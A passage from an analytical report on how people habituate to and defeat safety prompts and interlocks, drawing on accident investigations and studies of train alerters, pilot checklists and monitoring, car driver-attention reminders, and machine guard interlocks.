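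The NTSB disagreed. Its *Safety Recommendation* (1999) urged the regulator to require a "cognitive" alerter, one that an engineer could not reset by reflex, on every line without automatic train separation. *Effectiveness of Cognitive-Based and Conventional Alerters for Locomotive Engineers* (Dattel, Popkin and Pollard, 2002) describes a first trial of alternatives with four university students. The Federal Railroad Administration (2026) later sponsored simulator tests of another alternative, driver-state monitoring.

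The NTSB's letter gives no figures on how often engineers reset alerters while dozing. The accident that prompted it, at Delia, Kansas, in 1997, involved a locomotive with no alerter. The engineer had probably fallen asleep while his train spent more than nine minutes in a siding, and the board concluded that an alerter might have helped him stay awake. The board evidently thought a conventional alerter was much better than none, though it asked for a more demanding one.

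At Hoxie in 2014, the automatic horn did part of the engineer's job by resetting the alerter with every blast. The alerter normally gave a visual alarm for ten seconds, then a visual and audible alarm of growing intensity for another ten, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Meeting on 2014 Freight Trains' Collision* (2016). Occupational Health & Safety quoted Christopher Hart, then the safety board's acting chairman, as saying that the alerters had responded to automated events "as if they had been human inputs".

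The southbound train passed a flashing yellow signal, a yellow and a red, and hit the northbound train at 45 mph. The engineer had switched on the horn 4 minutes and 53 seconds before the impact. The Federal Railroad Administration found two intervals during the horn's cycling in which the alerter could otherwise have sounded. The horn stopped 44 seconds before the impact. The alerter's timing cycle at that speed was 53 seconds, so even a correctly wired one would not have sounded in that time.

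The regulator could not say that an alarm would have prevented the collision. The NTSB went somewhat further in *Collision of Two Union Pacific Railroad Freight Trains*, which lists the horn's effect on the alerter as a contributing factor. But the only measure the NTSB said would have prevented the accident was positive train control, which can stop a train without the crew's help. An alarm might have woken the crew, but a half-awake engineer could also have pressed the button and gone back to sleep.

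The two agencies also disagreed about whether the crew was asleep. The NTSB found that both men had dozed off, citing the engineer's inadequately treated sleep apnoea, the conductor's irregular schedule and the early hour. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Report HQ-2014-10* judged fatigue improbable for both. Its fatigue software relied on their work histories and, because neither man survived to provide information about his sleep, on default sleep settings. The software could easily have missed the effects of a sleep disorder, which makes the NTSB's explanation more convincing.

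Somebody switched off the horn after a level crossing, less than a minute before the collision, which is hard to explain if the crew was asleep. One possible explanation, based on the German recordings, is that a person wakes just long enough to perform a familiar action and then falls back asleep. But the crash destroyed the lead locomotive's recorder, and investigators could not even establish which of the two men was at the controls.

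### Evidence on the other side

Accident reports are a biased sample because they include warnings that drivers acknowledged and ignored, but not warnings that restored a driver's attention and prevented an accident. There is some evidence that warnings do restore attention. In a study of train drivers' eye movements that McLeod and colleagues cite, drivers were often not looking at the signal before the AWS sounded, and the sound drew their attention to it. Drivers in the British survey were also very positive about AWS and said they would consider the network less safe if railways used it only for signals.

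The rarity of emergency braking in Germany is also somewhat encouraging. Peter and colleagues cite an earlier investigation of a very large sample of drivers, in which horn warnings were not very frequent and forced stops were extremely rare. At the rate of use described at the start of this section, a driver who failed once in every 100,000 cycles would cause nearly four forced stops a year. That is too many to count as extremely rare, so the actual failure rate must have been lower.

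This is strong evidence that people will keep answering a prompt for years, at least when the prompt is hard to miss, the response is easy and failing to respond stops the train. The responses are not evidence that the drivers were alert, because the laboratory subjects also kept responding during light sleep.

In the United States, Ozdemir and colleagues tested more directly for habituation to alerts and did not find it. They put nine experienced locomotive engineers in a full-size simulator for four to six hours each, on a 300-mile freight route, and analysed the data from eight. The simulator's alerter showed a silent countdown for five seconds before it sounded. The engineers acknowledged every alert in time to avoid triggering the brakes.

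The experiment used a standard test to distinguish habituation from tiredness. An unfamiliar sound should restore a habituated person's response to the repeated one, but not a tired person's. The researchers played unfamiliar tones along the route and compared the last alerter response before each tone with the first one after it. If the drivers had habituated, they should have responded faster after the tone. Instead, their average response time rose from 3.52 seconds to 3.75 seconds, a difference that was not statistically significant.

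Eight people in a single session can't rule out much, as the researchers acknowledged. They thought most of the engineers were unusually attentive because the route and some of the rules were new to them and strangers were watching. By accident, the engineers could also hear reminder tones from the experimenter's laptop over the radio, up to 13 in a session. These acted as extra unfamiliar sounds, so the engineers may never have had a long enough stretch of ordinary alerts to habituate. They also had 9 to 28 years of experience, so any habituation that builds up over months would have been complete before they arrived, leaving little further decline to measure in an afternoon.

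The researchers were looking for slow responses, but an engineer who answers by reflex may respond very quickly, as the British drivers did. Even with hundreds of participants, finding no slowing would not show whether anyone was thinking about the train.

The unfamiliar tones tested the engineers' attention better than the alerter did. The researchers had asked the engineers to press a separate button whenever they heard a tone, and the engineers did so within 15 seconds for 59 of the 68 planned tones. They missed roughly one tone in eight, even though they acknowledged every alert. The comparison isn't quite fair, because an unanswered alerter stops the train while nothing happened after a missed tone, and the engineers were often busy with the horn or the radio when they missed one. But the alerter record was perfect, so it could not have revealed those misses. Ozdemir and colleagues recommended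 repeating the test on real locomotives, with cameras and unfamiliar tones, while engineers drive the routes they know.

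## Checks and monitoring left out under autopilot

An alerter stops the train if nobody responds to it. Most pilots' checks have no such safeguard, so a crew that skips one can usually take off as normal. Modern aircraft record the movements of their controls, which lets investigators count some skipped checks without asking anyone or watching from the cockpit.

On 31 May 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet ran off the end of a runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, and caught fire. All seven people on board died. The pilots had tried to take off with the gust lock on, a mechanism that holds the control surfaces still while the aircraft is parked. The checklist for after engine start includes moving the elevators, ailerons and rudder through their full range. The crew did not do this check, which would have shown them that the controls were locked.

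The crew rarely checked the flight controls before takeoff. A recorder on the aircraft had stored 176 takeoffs over nine months, including the accident takeoff, all flown by the same two pilots. The NTSB found a complete check before two of the 175 earlier takeoffs and a partial check, covering one or two of the three controls, before 16 (9%). The crew made no check before the other 157 (90%). In its summary, the NTSB called the oversight "habitual and not an anomaly".

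### Whether the Bedford crew got worse

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Lack Of Pre-Takeoff Control Checks* (2015) lists which of 176 takeoffs had a control check. The pilots made at least a partial check before eight of the first 14 takeoffs, but only ten of the other 162. The cutoff at 14 is arbitrary, but an even split also shows a decline, from 13 checks in the first 88 takeoffs to five in the last 88.

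The list starts with the earliest takeoff on the memory card. Both pilots had been flying this aircraft for about seven years, so the record covers only the later part of that time. There is some evidence that their checking was once better. A contract pilot who had flown with one of them two or three times several years earlier told investigators that this pilot made a full control check before each flight. He also said that the pilot worked from memory and did not go through the checklist item by item.

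Refresher training doesn't seem to have helped. Both men completed a course with 12 hours in a simulator in mid-September 2013, about three weeks after the recording begins. If their flights were evenly spaced, they finished it around the twelfth takeoff, shortly before the checks became rare.

The NTSB thought the likely explanation was *procedural drift*, a growing gap between written procedures and what people do. Pilots who repeat a check for years without finding a fault may come to see it as less important and start to skip it in favour of something that seems more useful. The board admitted it had little hard evidence of the pilots' motives, because it could not interview them and they had not recently flown with anyone who could describe their habits.

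The crew also missed a second chance to notice the lock. As a G-IV accelerates through 60 to 80 knots, the airflow pushes the elevators towards neutral and the control yoke moves back with them. Under the flight manual, the pilot should confirm this movement. The elevators had moved as they should on each of the 175 earlier takeoffs. The NTSB judged that the pilots, who had a lot to look at outside, were probably not watching closely for a movement that had always happened before.

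The operator's manual required pilots to complete every checklist and threatened dismissal for wilful violations, and the operator passed a safety audit in 2012. But the chief pilot, who was responsible for making sure the crew followed procedures, was one of the two men in the cockpit. The audit did not include watching a flight, and it relied on annual simulator checks as evidence that the pilots used checklists properly. A pilot can perform a check for an examiner once a year and skip it on every other day. The recorder held evidence of the skipped checks all along, but the company had no programme for reading it.

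An interlock should have guarded against the omission. With the gust lock on, it was supposed to stop the throttle levers at 6 degrees, too little for the aircraft to gain any real speed. In tests after the accident, the levers moved three to four times as far. The NTSB concluded that a working interlock would most likely have prevented the accident, but said it could not claim the same for protections that rely on pilots following procedures every time.

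### The same check on 143,756 flights

The NTSB asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), a trade body, to find out how common the omission was. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) uses data recorded on 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft between 2013 and 2015. A check counted as complete only if every required surface moved fully in both directions, allowing for sensor error.

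| | Flights | Share of all flights |
|---|---|---|
| Partial check | 22,458 | 15.62% |
| No valid check of any surface | 2,923 | 2.03% |
| All flights without a complete check | 25,381 | 17.66% |

Crews therefore left the check out entirely on about one flight in 50, far less often than the Bedford pilots did. More often, they did only part of it. A pilot who moves the yoke but forgets the rudder pedals would probably still discover an engaged gust lock, because the lock holds all three sets of surfaces, but would not notice a jammed rudder. The 17.66% figure is a fair measure of non-compliance, but it overstates how often a crew would have missed the fault that caused the Bedford accident.

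The study may understate the problem in business aviation as a whole. It could use only aircraft from programmes that monitor flight data, and NBAA estimated that only 1% of business operators had such a programme. These operators had chosen to have their flying examined, and they were presumably more careful than average.

The report also shows how crews responded to the Bedford accident, which this omission caused and which killed seven people. Before the accident, crews made no check on an average of 2.80% of flights. After the accident and the preliminary report two weeks later, the average fell to 1.47%. The monthly rate fell to a low of 0.91% in October 2014 but was back at the three-year average of about 2% by the end of 2015. Partial checks did not change significantly. The overall rate was 17.66% up to the release of the final accident report in September 2015 and 17.58% in the three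 months after it. The accident seems to have led some crews who had been skipping the check entirely to start doing it for a while, but to have had little effect on crews who did it only partially.

NBAA blamed complacency and a lack of professional discipline, but its figures can't really be used to separate these from other causes. They are totals for the whole group, so the 17.66% could come from most crews cutting the check short occasionally or from a minority doing so on nearly every flight. The project team also noticed that manufacturers described the check differently, which may have left some pilots unsure what a complete one involved. Because the report doesn't follow individual crews, it can't show whether they got worse with experience. Across the fleet, compliance was mediocre at the start of the three years and about the same at the end.

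### Airline crews with an observer behind them

A two-pilot flight department lacks some of the defences that large airlines have against pilots drifting from standard procedures. The NTSB pointed out that airline pilots often fly with colleagues they have just met and need standard procedures to work together. Two pilots who fly only with each other can drift in the same way, with no other colleague to notice that their habits are unusual.

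Berman's observations of 60 airline flights complicate this argument. Dismukes and Berman counted 899 deviations from procedure, about 15 per flight, including the checklist deviations described earlier. Pilots flying together for the first time averaged 22.4 per flight, compared with 14.2 for crews who had flown together before. However, only eight flights were first pairings, and the difference was only marginally significant. It was clearest in the handling of the aircraft and its systems, where strangers might coordinate less smoothly. Familiar crews may well make fewer slips but still be more likely to agree tacitly that a particular check isn't worth doing. The study can't settle this because the observer usually couldn't tell a slip from a deliberate omission.

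Monitoring failed more often than checklists did. Berman recorded 391 monitoring deviations, and in 211 of them a pilot made a required callout late or not at all. Most often this was "one thousand to go", which the monitoring pilot should say as the aircraft approaches its assigned altitude. An automatic chime sounds shortly after the call is due. If the pilot spoke only after the chime, the researchers counted a deviation, because the chime had prompted the call and it was no longer a check independent of the aircraft.

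Other people rarely corrected these lapses. Pilots also left out 113 required verifications, such as confirming a new altitude that a colleague had entered, and somebody caught one of these, compared with about a third of the deviations in flying and operating the aircraft. A missing verification leaves no visible sign, unlike a wrongly set switch, which may also cause trouble within minutes. Captains who were monitoring caught 28% of the first officer's deviations, while first officers caught 12% of the captain's. The data can't show whether the first officers noticed less or were reluctant to speak up.

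In a sample of 31 flights, 89% of the deviations had no visible effect except to weaken a safeguard, so pilots got very little feedback when they left something out. Some deviations were more serious. Eight crews continued to land even though their speed, power or flight path was still outside the limits at the point where the airline's rules required a stable approach.

Dismukes and Berman point out that the error rate per opportunity was probably well under 1%, since one airline's checklists had 197 items to call out, each with a response and several ways to get it wrong. Deviations were also unevenly spread across crews. Crews who made many before takeoff tended to make many afterwards, which suggests that some crews are consistently less strict than others.

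Pilots in their first year on an aircraft type and in their seat deviated about as often as the rest, with no detectable difference. However, these airlines hired only experienced pilots, so even the newcomers had flown for years and could have formed habits elsewhere.

### What pilots think about while they monitor

An observer can see a missed callout but not what the pilot was thinking at the time, so Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, asked pilots during simulated flights. Sixteen Boeing 747 pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, monitored in a full-motion simulator while a colleague flew. Each pilot had nine altitude callouts to make. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether the pilot was thinking about the flight or about something else.

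The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25%, though they knew researchers were watching. Only one pilot made all nine. They did no worse on the third callout of a flight segment than on the first. Segments lasted only 16.5 minutes on average, but much of the vigilance decrement in laboratory studies appears within that time. Casner and Schooler think that radio calls and other jobs kept the pilots from settling into a long, unbroken watch, and that their minds wandered when they were free.

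Talking and operating equipment both interfered with callouts. Pilots made 42% of the callouts that fell due during these tasks, compared with 82% when they were doing neither. But they were usually doing neither, so more of the misses came then (20, compared with 15 during the tasks). Fewer distractions would have prevented some of the omissions, but probably not most of them.

The pilots reported off-task thoughts in answer to 36% of the questions. UCSB's *Mission Impossible?*, the university's account of the study, gives a figure of up to 50% when nothing interrupted them. During the approach, there were gaps between assigned altitudes, and pilots tended to let their minds wander when they would not miss a callout. During the arrival, pilots became responsible for the next callout as soon as they finished one, so they had no convenient time for their minds to wander, but their minds wandered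 anyway and they missed callouts.

An earlier experiment examined whether automation itself encourages this. In Casner and Schooler's *Thoughts in Flight* (2014), 18 pilots flew a simulated arrival into New York and chose how much of the descent to hand over to the flight computer. As designers had hoped, pilots spent more time thinking ahead about the flight when they used the higher level of automation (56% of answers, compared with 29% at the lower level). Off-task thoughts were about equally common at both levels. They varied much more with how well the flight was going, making up 21% of answers when the pilot was meeting the assigned altitudes and speeds and 7% when the pilot was missing them. They were most common, at 25%, when nobody was adjusting the automation.

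Pilots' thoughts drifted when the automation was working, which fits the pattern of automation complacency. The comparison between levels is weak because the pilots chose their own settings and only 24 of the 144 answers came from the lower level. A pilot in trouble also has a reason to concentrate. The worry is that a pilot's mind may wander during a fault that produces no sign of trouble.

Neither experiment followed anyone for longer than a day, so they show that very experienced pilots monitor imperfectly from the first few minutes, but they don't show whether the same pilots monitored better 10,000 hours earlier.

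### Crews that stop answering

Lapses in monitoring can last much longer than the few seconds of a missed callout. On 21 October 2009, the two pilots of Northwest Airlines flight 188, an Airbus A320 flying from San Diego to Minneapolis, had no radio contact with controllers for about an hour and a quarter. They flew more than 100 miles past their destination at cruising altitude. Both told investigators that they had been awake, with laptops open, discussing a new crew-scheduling system. Controllers and the airline's dispatchers had been trying to reach them, but the episode ended when a flight attendant called to ask when they would land.

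Both pilots of Batik Air flight 6723 fell asleep on 25 January 2024 while flying an A320 with 153 passengers from Kendari to Jakarta. The captain had arranged with the first officer to take a rest, and the first officer, who had month-old twins at home, then fell asleep unintentionally. Indonesian investigators found that neither pilot responded for about 28 minutes. The captain woke on his own, saw that the aircraft was off its route and woke the first officer, and everyone landed safely.

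In both cases the autopilot kept the aircraft level and flying smoothly, so the people in the cabin had no reason for alarm. Having two pilots is supposed to be a safeguard, since one can notice when the other stops responding. But both Northwest pilots were absorbed in the same conversation, and the Batik Air captain's plan to rest relied on a colleague who was also short of sleep. Neither event required habits to slip over years, and a tired or engrossed crew could do the same in its first week.

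Some long-haul aircraft, including versions of the Boeing 747 and 777, have a monitor for pilot inactivity that works much like an American alerter. A timer restarts whenever a pilot uses certain controls, such as the autopilot panel, the flight computer's keypad or the radio's transmit switch. If nobody touches any of them for a set time during the cruise, a message appears on the display. If the pilots still don't respond, a more urgent alert follows with a loud sound. Using any of the monitored controls cancels the alert.

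A train can brake to a stop if its driver doesn't respond, but an airliner has to keep flying, so the monitor sounds an alarm and leaves the autopilot engaged. That might well have been enough in the Batik Air case, because an alarm would probably wake a sleeping pilot. It wouldn't help if both pilots were unconscious, and a drowsy pilot could silence it by reflex, as with the alerter.

Detection would matter more if only one pilot were on duty. Manufacturers and some operators have proposed this for the cruise, with the other pilot resting outside the cockpit. A study commissioned by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and published in 2025 concluded that, with current cockpit designs, nobody could adequately show this to be as safe as having two pilots on duty. The unresolved hazards included pilot incapacitation, drowsiness, and the loss of a colleague to cross-check each action.

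The study concludes that safety has not been proven, not that danger has. But choosing how often to check that a pilot is still responsive is clearly difficult. A short interval between prompts would detect a collapse quickly, but would also give the pilot a lot of practice at answering by reflex. A long interval would be less of a nuisance, but could leave an aircraft unattended for many minutes. Today the second pilot can notice between prompts that a colleague looks unwell or has stopped making sense, and a count of button presses would show neither.

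### Attention reminders in cars

Drivers of partly automated cars now have a similar task, with far less training. Systems such as Tesla's Autopilot and Volvo's Pilot Assist steer within the lane and keep a distance from the car ahead, while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Many of these systems check that a driver is there by measuring torque, the slight turning force of a hand on the steering wheel. If the sensor detects none for a while, the car displays a reminder, then adds flashing and beeps. Autopilot eventually slows the car and turns off its steering for the rest of the drive.

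The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, has lent such cars to volunteers for a month at a time, which is long enough to see habits form. For a study published in 2020, it lent 20 drivers either a car with adaptive cruise control, which manages only speed and distance, or a Volvo that also had Pilot Assist, which steers. At first the Volvo drivers were about as attentive with Pilot Assist on as with it off. By the end of the month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using it as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel with it on as when driving unaided.

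These drivers' behaviour clearly got worse within weeks as they gained experience. The group was small, and people who volunteer for a study with cameras in the car may be unusually careful.

A second IIHS study, published in 2024, looked at how people adapt to the reminders. Fourteen drivers new to Autopilot drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered about 12,000 miles with the system on and received nearly 3,900 warnings, roughly one every three miles. From the first week to the last, initial reminders became 26% more frequent, while warnings that escalated to a later stage fell by 64%.

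Escalations dropped, but the cameras showed that around each reminder the drivers increasingly looked away, took their hands off the wheel or did something else. A manufacturer who logged only escalations might report the drop as an improvement in safety. The drivers had learned how long they had to respond and what response was enough, usually a nudge of the wheel within a few seconds. Like the German train drivers, they became better at operating the device, which made it a less reliable measure of their attention.

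The design is partly to blame. About half the warnings came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. If a reminder is wrong half the time, people learn to respond by jiggling the wheel, and they learn little about whether they have been watching the road.

### Devices that imitate a hand

A weight can trigger a sensor that responds to a small force on the steering wheel. By 2018 an American company was selling the Autopilot Buddy, a magnetic weight that clipped to a Tesla's steering wheel and stopped the reminders. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, ordered the company to stop selling it for use on public roads. Similar products appeared under other names.

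Drivers don't need a special product to defeat the steering-wheel reminder. In 2021 the magazine Consumer Reports got a Tesla to drive around its test track with nobody in the driver's seat by hanging a weighted chain on the wheel and leaving the seat belt buckled. The car gave no warning that the seat was empty. The demonstration showed that the reminder was easy to defeat, but there seem to be no good figures on how many owners do it.

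Drivers who adapt to the reminder, as IIHS observed, still have to be awake and break off from other things every so often to nudge the wheel. Hanging a weight on the wheel removes that requirement. The car then can't distinguish a sleeping driver from a careful one, much as the Hoxie locomotive's alerter registered an automatic horn as activity by the engineer. Workers who tape down machine guards also defeat a safety device, but a bypassed guard on a press mainly endangers the worker, while a weight on a steering wheel also endangers other people on the road.

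### The Autopilot recall and what followed

NHTSA opened an investigation of Autopilot in August 2021, after a series of crashes in which Teslas hit stationary emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. According to the recall notice, Autopilot's controls might not be prominent or extensive enough to prevent misuse, although Tesla did not agree with the regulator's analysis. Tesla issued a software update that made alerts more conspicuous, added checks when drivers turned on automated steering, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored the alerts.

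When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot had apparently played a role. It also counted 211 frontal collisions, some of them fatal, in which an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or soften the impact.

NHTSA concluded that Autopilot let drivers do too much with too little supervision, and that its methods of keeping them engaged were weaker than other manufacturers'.

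The crash reports don't show whether these drivers had grown careless over months or had trusted the car too much from the first day.

NHTSA opened a second investigation on the day it closed the first, to find out whether the recall had worked. Cars with the new software had continued to crash. The regulator also objected that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. The safeguard will do little for drivers who find reminders annoying if they can turn it off.

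In January 2026 Tesla stopped including Autopilot's steering function on new cars in the United States and Canada, and encouraged buyers to choose its more capable paid system, which also requires supervision. Cars already on the road kept Autopilot's steering function. NHTSA has relied on recalls and inquiries rather than a general standard for how cars should check that drivers are paying attention. The European Union requires all new cars to warn drivers who appear distracted, starting in July 2026. Cars usually detect distraction with a camera pointed at the driver's face.

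## Interlocks and watch alarms defeated, and inspections signed for but not done

Factory workers were bypassing safety sensors long before drivers hung weights on steering wheels. The sensor is usually part of a guard interlock. A computer-controlled lathe or milling machine has a switch on its frame and a metal tongue, called an actuator, on its door. Closing the door pushes the tongue into the switch, completing a circuit that lets the machine run. Opening the door pulls the tongue out and stops the machine. Many machines also keep the door locked until the moving parts stop.

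To run the machine with the door open, a worker only needs another piece of metal that fits the switch. SafeWork SA (2023), South Australia's workplace regulator, issued a warning after one of these machines trapped a worker, who suffered broken ribs. Someone had overridden the door interlock with a home-made metal key.

Interlocks show how people treat a safety device that keeps obstructing their work. An interlock gets in the way whenever a worker needs to see or reach inside the machine, which may be many times a shift. A periodic confirmation can also obstruct work if the prompts interrupt other jobs or a missed answer stops a plant that was running well. But an interlock doesn't require a response at set times, so it can't show whether people tire of answering a prompt.

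### Where the 37% figure comes from

The best-known estimate is that about 37% of protective devices are defeated. It comes from *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), a study for Germany's industrial accident insurers. The estimate is based on 940 answers to a short questionnaire, collected mostly at training courses, rather than on inspections of a sample of machines. The researchers considered a full count but rejected it as too expensive, since the metalworking insurers alone covered about 133,000 firms.

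The questionnaire asked respondents to estimate the percentages of protective devices on machines that were permanently and temporarily defeated. The average answers were 14.11% and 22.72%, and the 37% is their sum. Around 65% of the respondents were insurers' inspectors or company safety specialists, and the rest were other course participants from the firms, so the common description of them as about 1,000 experts is a little generous.

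Their estimates varied widely, with standard deviations of 14.5 and 20 percentage points, about as large as the averages. The estimates add up to 32% for safety specialists employed by the firms and 38% for the inspectors. A representative of the carmaker Audi told the researchers that he could not confirm such enormous frequencies from his company's experience. He had an obvious reason to say so, but a later survey suggests that tampering may really be less common at big manufacturers.

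Other organisations have reported the figure inconsistently. A press release from the insurers, still published by DGUV, their present umbrella body, applies it to "all stationary industrial machines". KAN's *Machine safety* (2012), from a German body that represents workplace safety in standard-setting, applies it to protective devices on machinery in general. ISSA, the International Social Security Association, limits it to devices on metalworking machines but presents it as a study's finding rather than an estimate. The original questionnaire was about protective devices, and the researchers sought out people who worked in metalworking firms or inspected them. The 37% is therefore an estimate by people in the trade of the share of protective devices on metalworking machines that are defeated at least some of the time.

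The share of devices defeated can differ widely from the share of machines affected. If every machine had three protective devices and 37% of all devices were defeated, the share of machines with at least one defeated device could be anything from 37%, if the defeated devices were all on the same machines, to 100%, if they were spread out.

### A newer survey with a lower figure

The insurers' research institute repeated the survey between 2020 and 2022, this time in all industries. DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen* reports the answers of 839 people, most of them safety specialists. On average, they estimated that workers defeated protective devices on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and for particular tasks on 17.2%. The estimated total for wood and metal firms was 29.6%.

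Both surveys support the claim that defeating is common in German industry, but neither is good enough to measure a trend. The figures for metalworking, 37% in the old survey and about 30% in the new one, aren't directly comparable because the old survey asked about devices and the new one about machines. The institute also recruited people through trade fairs, magazines and social media, which would attract those already interested in the subject. Of the respondents, 57.3% said there was less defeating than ten years earlier and 18.5% said there was more.

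The Swiss insurer Suva surveyed 300 companies and found defeated devices in half of them, according to Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah (2020) in *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards*. The share of devices that were defeated could be almost anything, because a single dummy key is enough to count a company as affected.

### What workers gain by it

In the other half of the 2006 study, inspectors filled in a long questionnaire whenever they found a defeated device on their ordinary visits. The 202 cases they recorded suggest that people defeat devices more to get the job done than out of recklessness.

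Many of the machines were relatively modern. More than half of those with a known year of manufacture dated from 1995 or later, and about half of all 202 carried the CE mark, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets European safety rules. The inspectors' forms included ratings of how much each device hindered the work, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very strongly). Blocking the view of the work was rated the greatest hindrance, at 2.6, followed by restricting the machine's uses and slowing the work down, both at about 2. Asked on the forms what they gained by defeating the device, operators mentioned faster work or higher output in about a quarter of their answers.

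Among the machines on which someone had defeated a device for automatic running or for setting up, 30 to 40% had no safe way to do that job with the device working. Defeating the device was also easy, taking about 12 minutes on average and, in roughly three-quarters of cases, no special tool. If a working interlock adds one minute to each of 20 interruptions in a shift, an operator who defeats it makes up those 12 minutes before the shift is over.

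In over two-thirds of cases, workers who had defeated an interlock for one awkward task left it defeated during automatic running, when the machine moves fastest and there is least reason to have the door open. They did so even though more than 90% of the changes were quick to reverse.

Operators saw less danger in the machines with defeated safety devices than inspectors and safety specialists did, rating them 2.53 on average on a six-point scale, compared with 4.23. Apfeld and colleagues explain this partly by experience, since people who have done a dangerous thing many times without harm come to regard it as safe. An accident or near-accident had already happened at about 20% of the machines, though the defeated device was not always the cause.

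The operators' side of this comparison is less reliable than it looks. Inspectors completed only about 31% of the forms on the spot, and the instructions allowed them to answer for operators they couldn't ask. The 2.53 therefore partly reflects inspectors' guesses at what operators believed.

*Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks* (RR974), a study for HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, found much the same reasons by talking to people who worked with computer-controlled machine tools. Managers, supervisors and operators all felt that defeating interlocks was the norm. People did this when setting up the machine, proving (a trial run of a new program), clearing away metal shavings and deburring (smoothing rough edges), usually by putting a spare key in the switch. They complained that they couldn't see the work through the guard or that the guard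 didn't suit an oddly shaped part, and some thought that manufacturers fitted guards mainly to protect themselves in court.

This was a small study of small and medium-sized companies, and HSE warns that its findings may not hold for the whole industry. It can't provide a British figure to compare with the 37%. But the operators gave reasons very similar to those given in Germany, and the two groups are unlikely to have copied each other.

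### Predicting defeat from its benefits

If people defeat devices because they benefit from it, a designer should be able to predict which ones they will defeat. The German insurers' institute built an assessment table on this idea, and the international standard on interlocks includes the table as guidance. The designer lists every task people will have to do on the machine, including cleaning and clearing jams, and every mode the machine can run in. For each combination, the designer checks whether the task is possible with the device working. If it isn't, somebody will almost certainly defeat the device. Otherwise, the designer rates how much faster, easier or more precise the task would be without the device, and how much better the worker could see. If the benefit is large, people have a strong incentive to defeat the device, and the designer should change the machine.

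At Audi, workers on older presses used a dummy plug to get round the fence at the back, so that they could clear scrap without stopping production. The newer automated presses run more reliably, so workers no longer have a reason to go in. KAN therefore puts reducing the incentive to defeat a safety device ahead of making the device harder to defeat or programming the machine to detect tampering. A safety officer at the toolmaker Meissner said that a determined employee could defeat any device.

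The theory is plausible, but nobody has tested it as thoroughly as its place in a standard might suggest. All 202 German machines in the study had a defeated device, so the study can show that these devices were annoying, but not that they were more annoying than the devices workers left alone.

Haghighi and colleagues had a chance to make that comparison when they adapted the method for machines already in use. They started from a list of 72 possible incentives gathered from earlier research and built a tool that estimates how likely workers are to bypass a safeguard. Five safety practitioners then tried it on 18 machines and 37 activities in four Quebec plants, and gave it an overall satisfaction score of 82%. But the practitioners chose machines that workers in their plants were already bypassing, so a tool that rated every machine as likely to be bypassed would have done well in this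 trial. The score shows that the practitioners found the tool useful, but not that it can predict which safeguards workers will bypass.

The same reasoning gives fairly clear predictions for periodic confirmations. Pressing a button once an hour takes the operator of the hypothetical gas plant a few seconds, so wiring up a relay would hardly be worth the trouble. But if the walk round the tank yard took 80 minutes, the operator could not do both jobs as written, because there are at most 70 minutes between one press and the next deadline. The relay would then seem like a sensible fix. Frequent false stops would have a similar effect. The reasoning also applies to software, where some users of AI agents turn off approval prompts that keep interrupting them.

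### Supervisors who know

Firms often know that their interlocks are being defeated. In the 2006 study, the firm tolerated the practice in almost 60% of the 202 cases, and in about 14%, according to the forms, it expected operators to do it. In 19 cases the manufacturer's technicians had shown the customer how to defeat the interlock, and in ten cases the machine had arrived with the necessary tool.

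In the newer survey, 50.8% of respondents knew of at least one case in which a supervisor was aware of a defeated device. These respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected, compared with 22.9% among those whose supervisors did not tolerate defeating. Of the first group, 36.8% reported an accident caused by defeating a device, compared with 17.9% of the second. DGUV takes this as evidence that managers have a massive influence.

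Managers probably do have a lot of influence, but the comparison exaggerates it. The question was whether a supervisor had *ever* known of a case, and a supervisor has many more chances to learn of one in a plant where workers defeat a third of the machines than in a plant where they defeat a few. Widespread defeating could therefore produce the link even if supervisors made no difference. Firm size also inflates the link, because small firms reported both more defeating (37.1% of machines, compared with 23.1% in large firms) and more tolerance of it.

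A firm that tolerates the defeating of interlocks may still care about safety. Audi said it looked for the cause instead of imposing penalties, because its safety staff needed people to report the problem. Meissner confiscated the home-made door contacts and threatened repeat offenders with action under employment law. Audi's approach should bring more cases to light, so a count of reported cases could easily make Audi look worse than Meissner.

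### Whether anyone tests the interlocks

An interlock can fail without tampering, through a broken spring or a misaligned switch. The machine still runs normally, and the fault stays hidden until someone opens the door, so somebody has to test the interlock from time to time. These tests are the closest thing in a factory to a periodic confirmation, because a person has to keep doing them and they almost always find nothing wrong.

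Regulators ask for regular safety checks. WorkSafe New Zealand tells employers to arrange and record daily safety checks on computer-controlled machines. According to SafeWork SA's *Machine Guarding Factsheet 2026* (2026), regular inspections must ensure that interlocks are in place and working before use.

There is little evidence on whether people carry out such tests. *Machinery Safety Survey Results* (Hutter, 2015) reports on a questionnaire that a committee of the US National Safety Council sent to more than 3,000 safety professionals in 2013. Only 111 replied, and 31 of them (28%) said their interlocks were not tested every time a machine went into production. About 52% said tests happened less than once a shift, 39% once a shift and 9% more often. Twelve knew of an interlock failure that had caused an injury.

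Fewer than 4% of those asked took part, and people who test their interlocks diligently seem more likely to respond to such a survey. A more basic problem is that respondents reported how often they tested, not how often they missed a test that was due. A plant that tests once a week may be following a weekly schedule or neglecting a daily one. More than 77% of respondents said the machine's supplier had given them no test interval.

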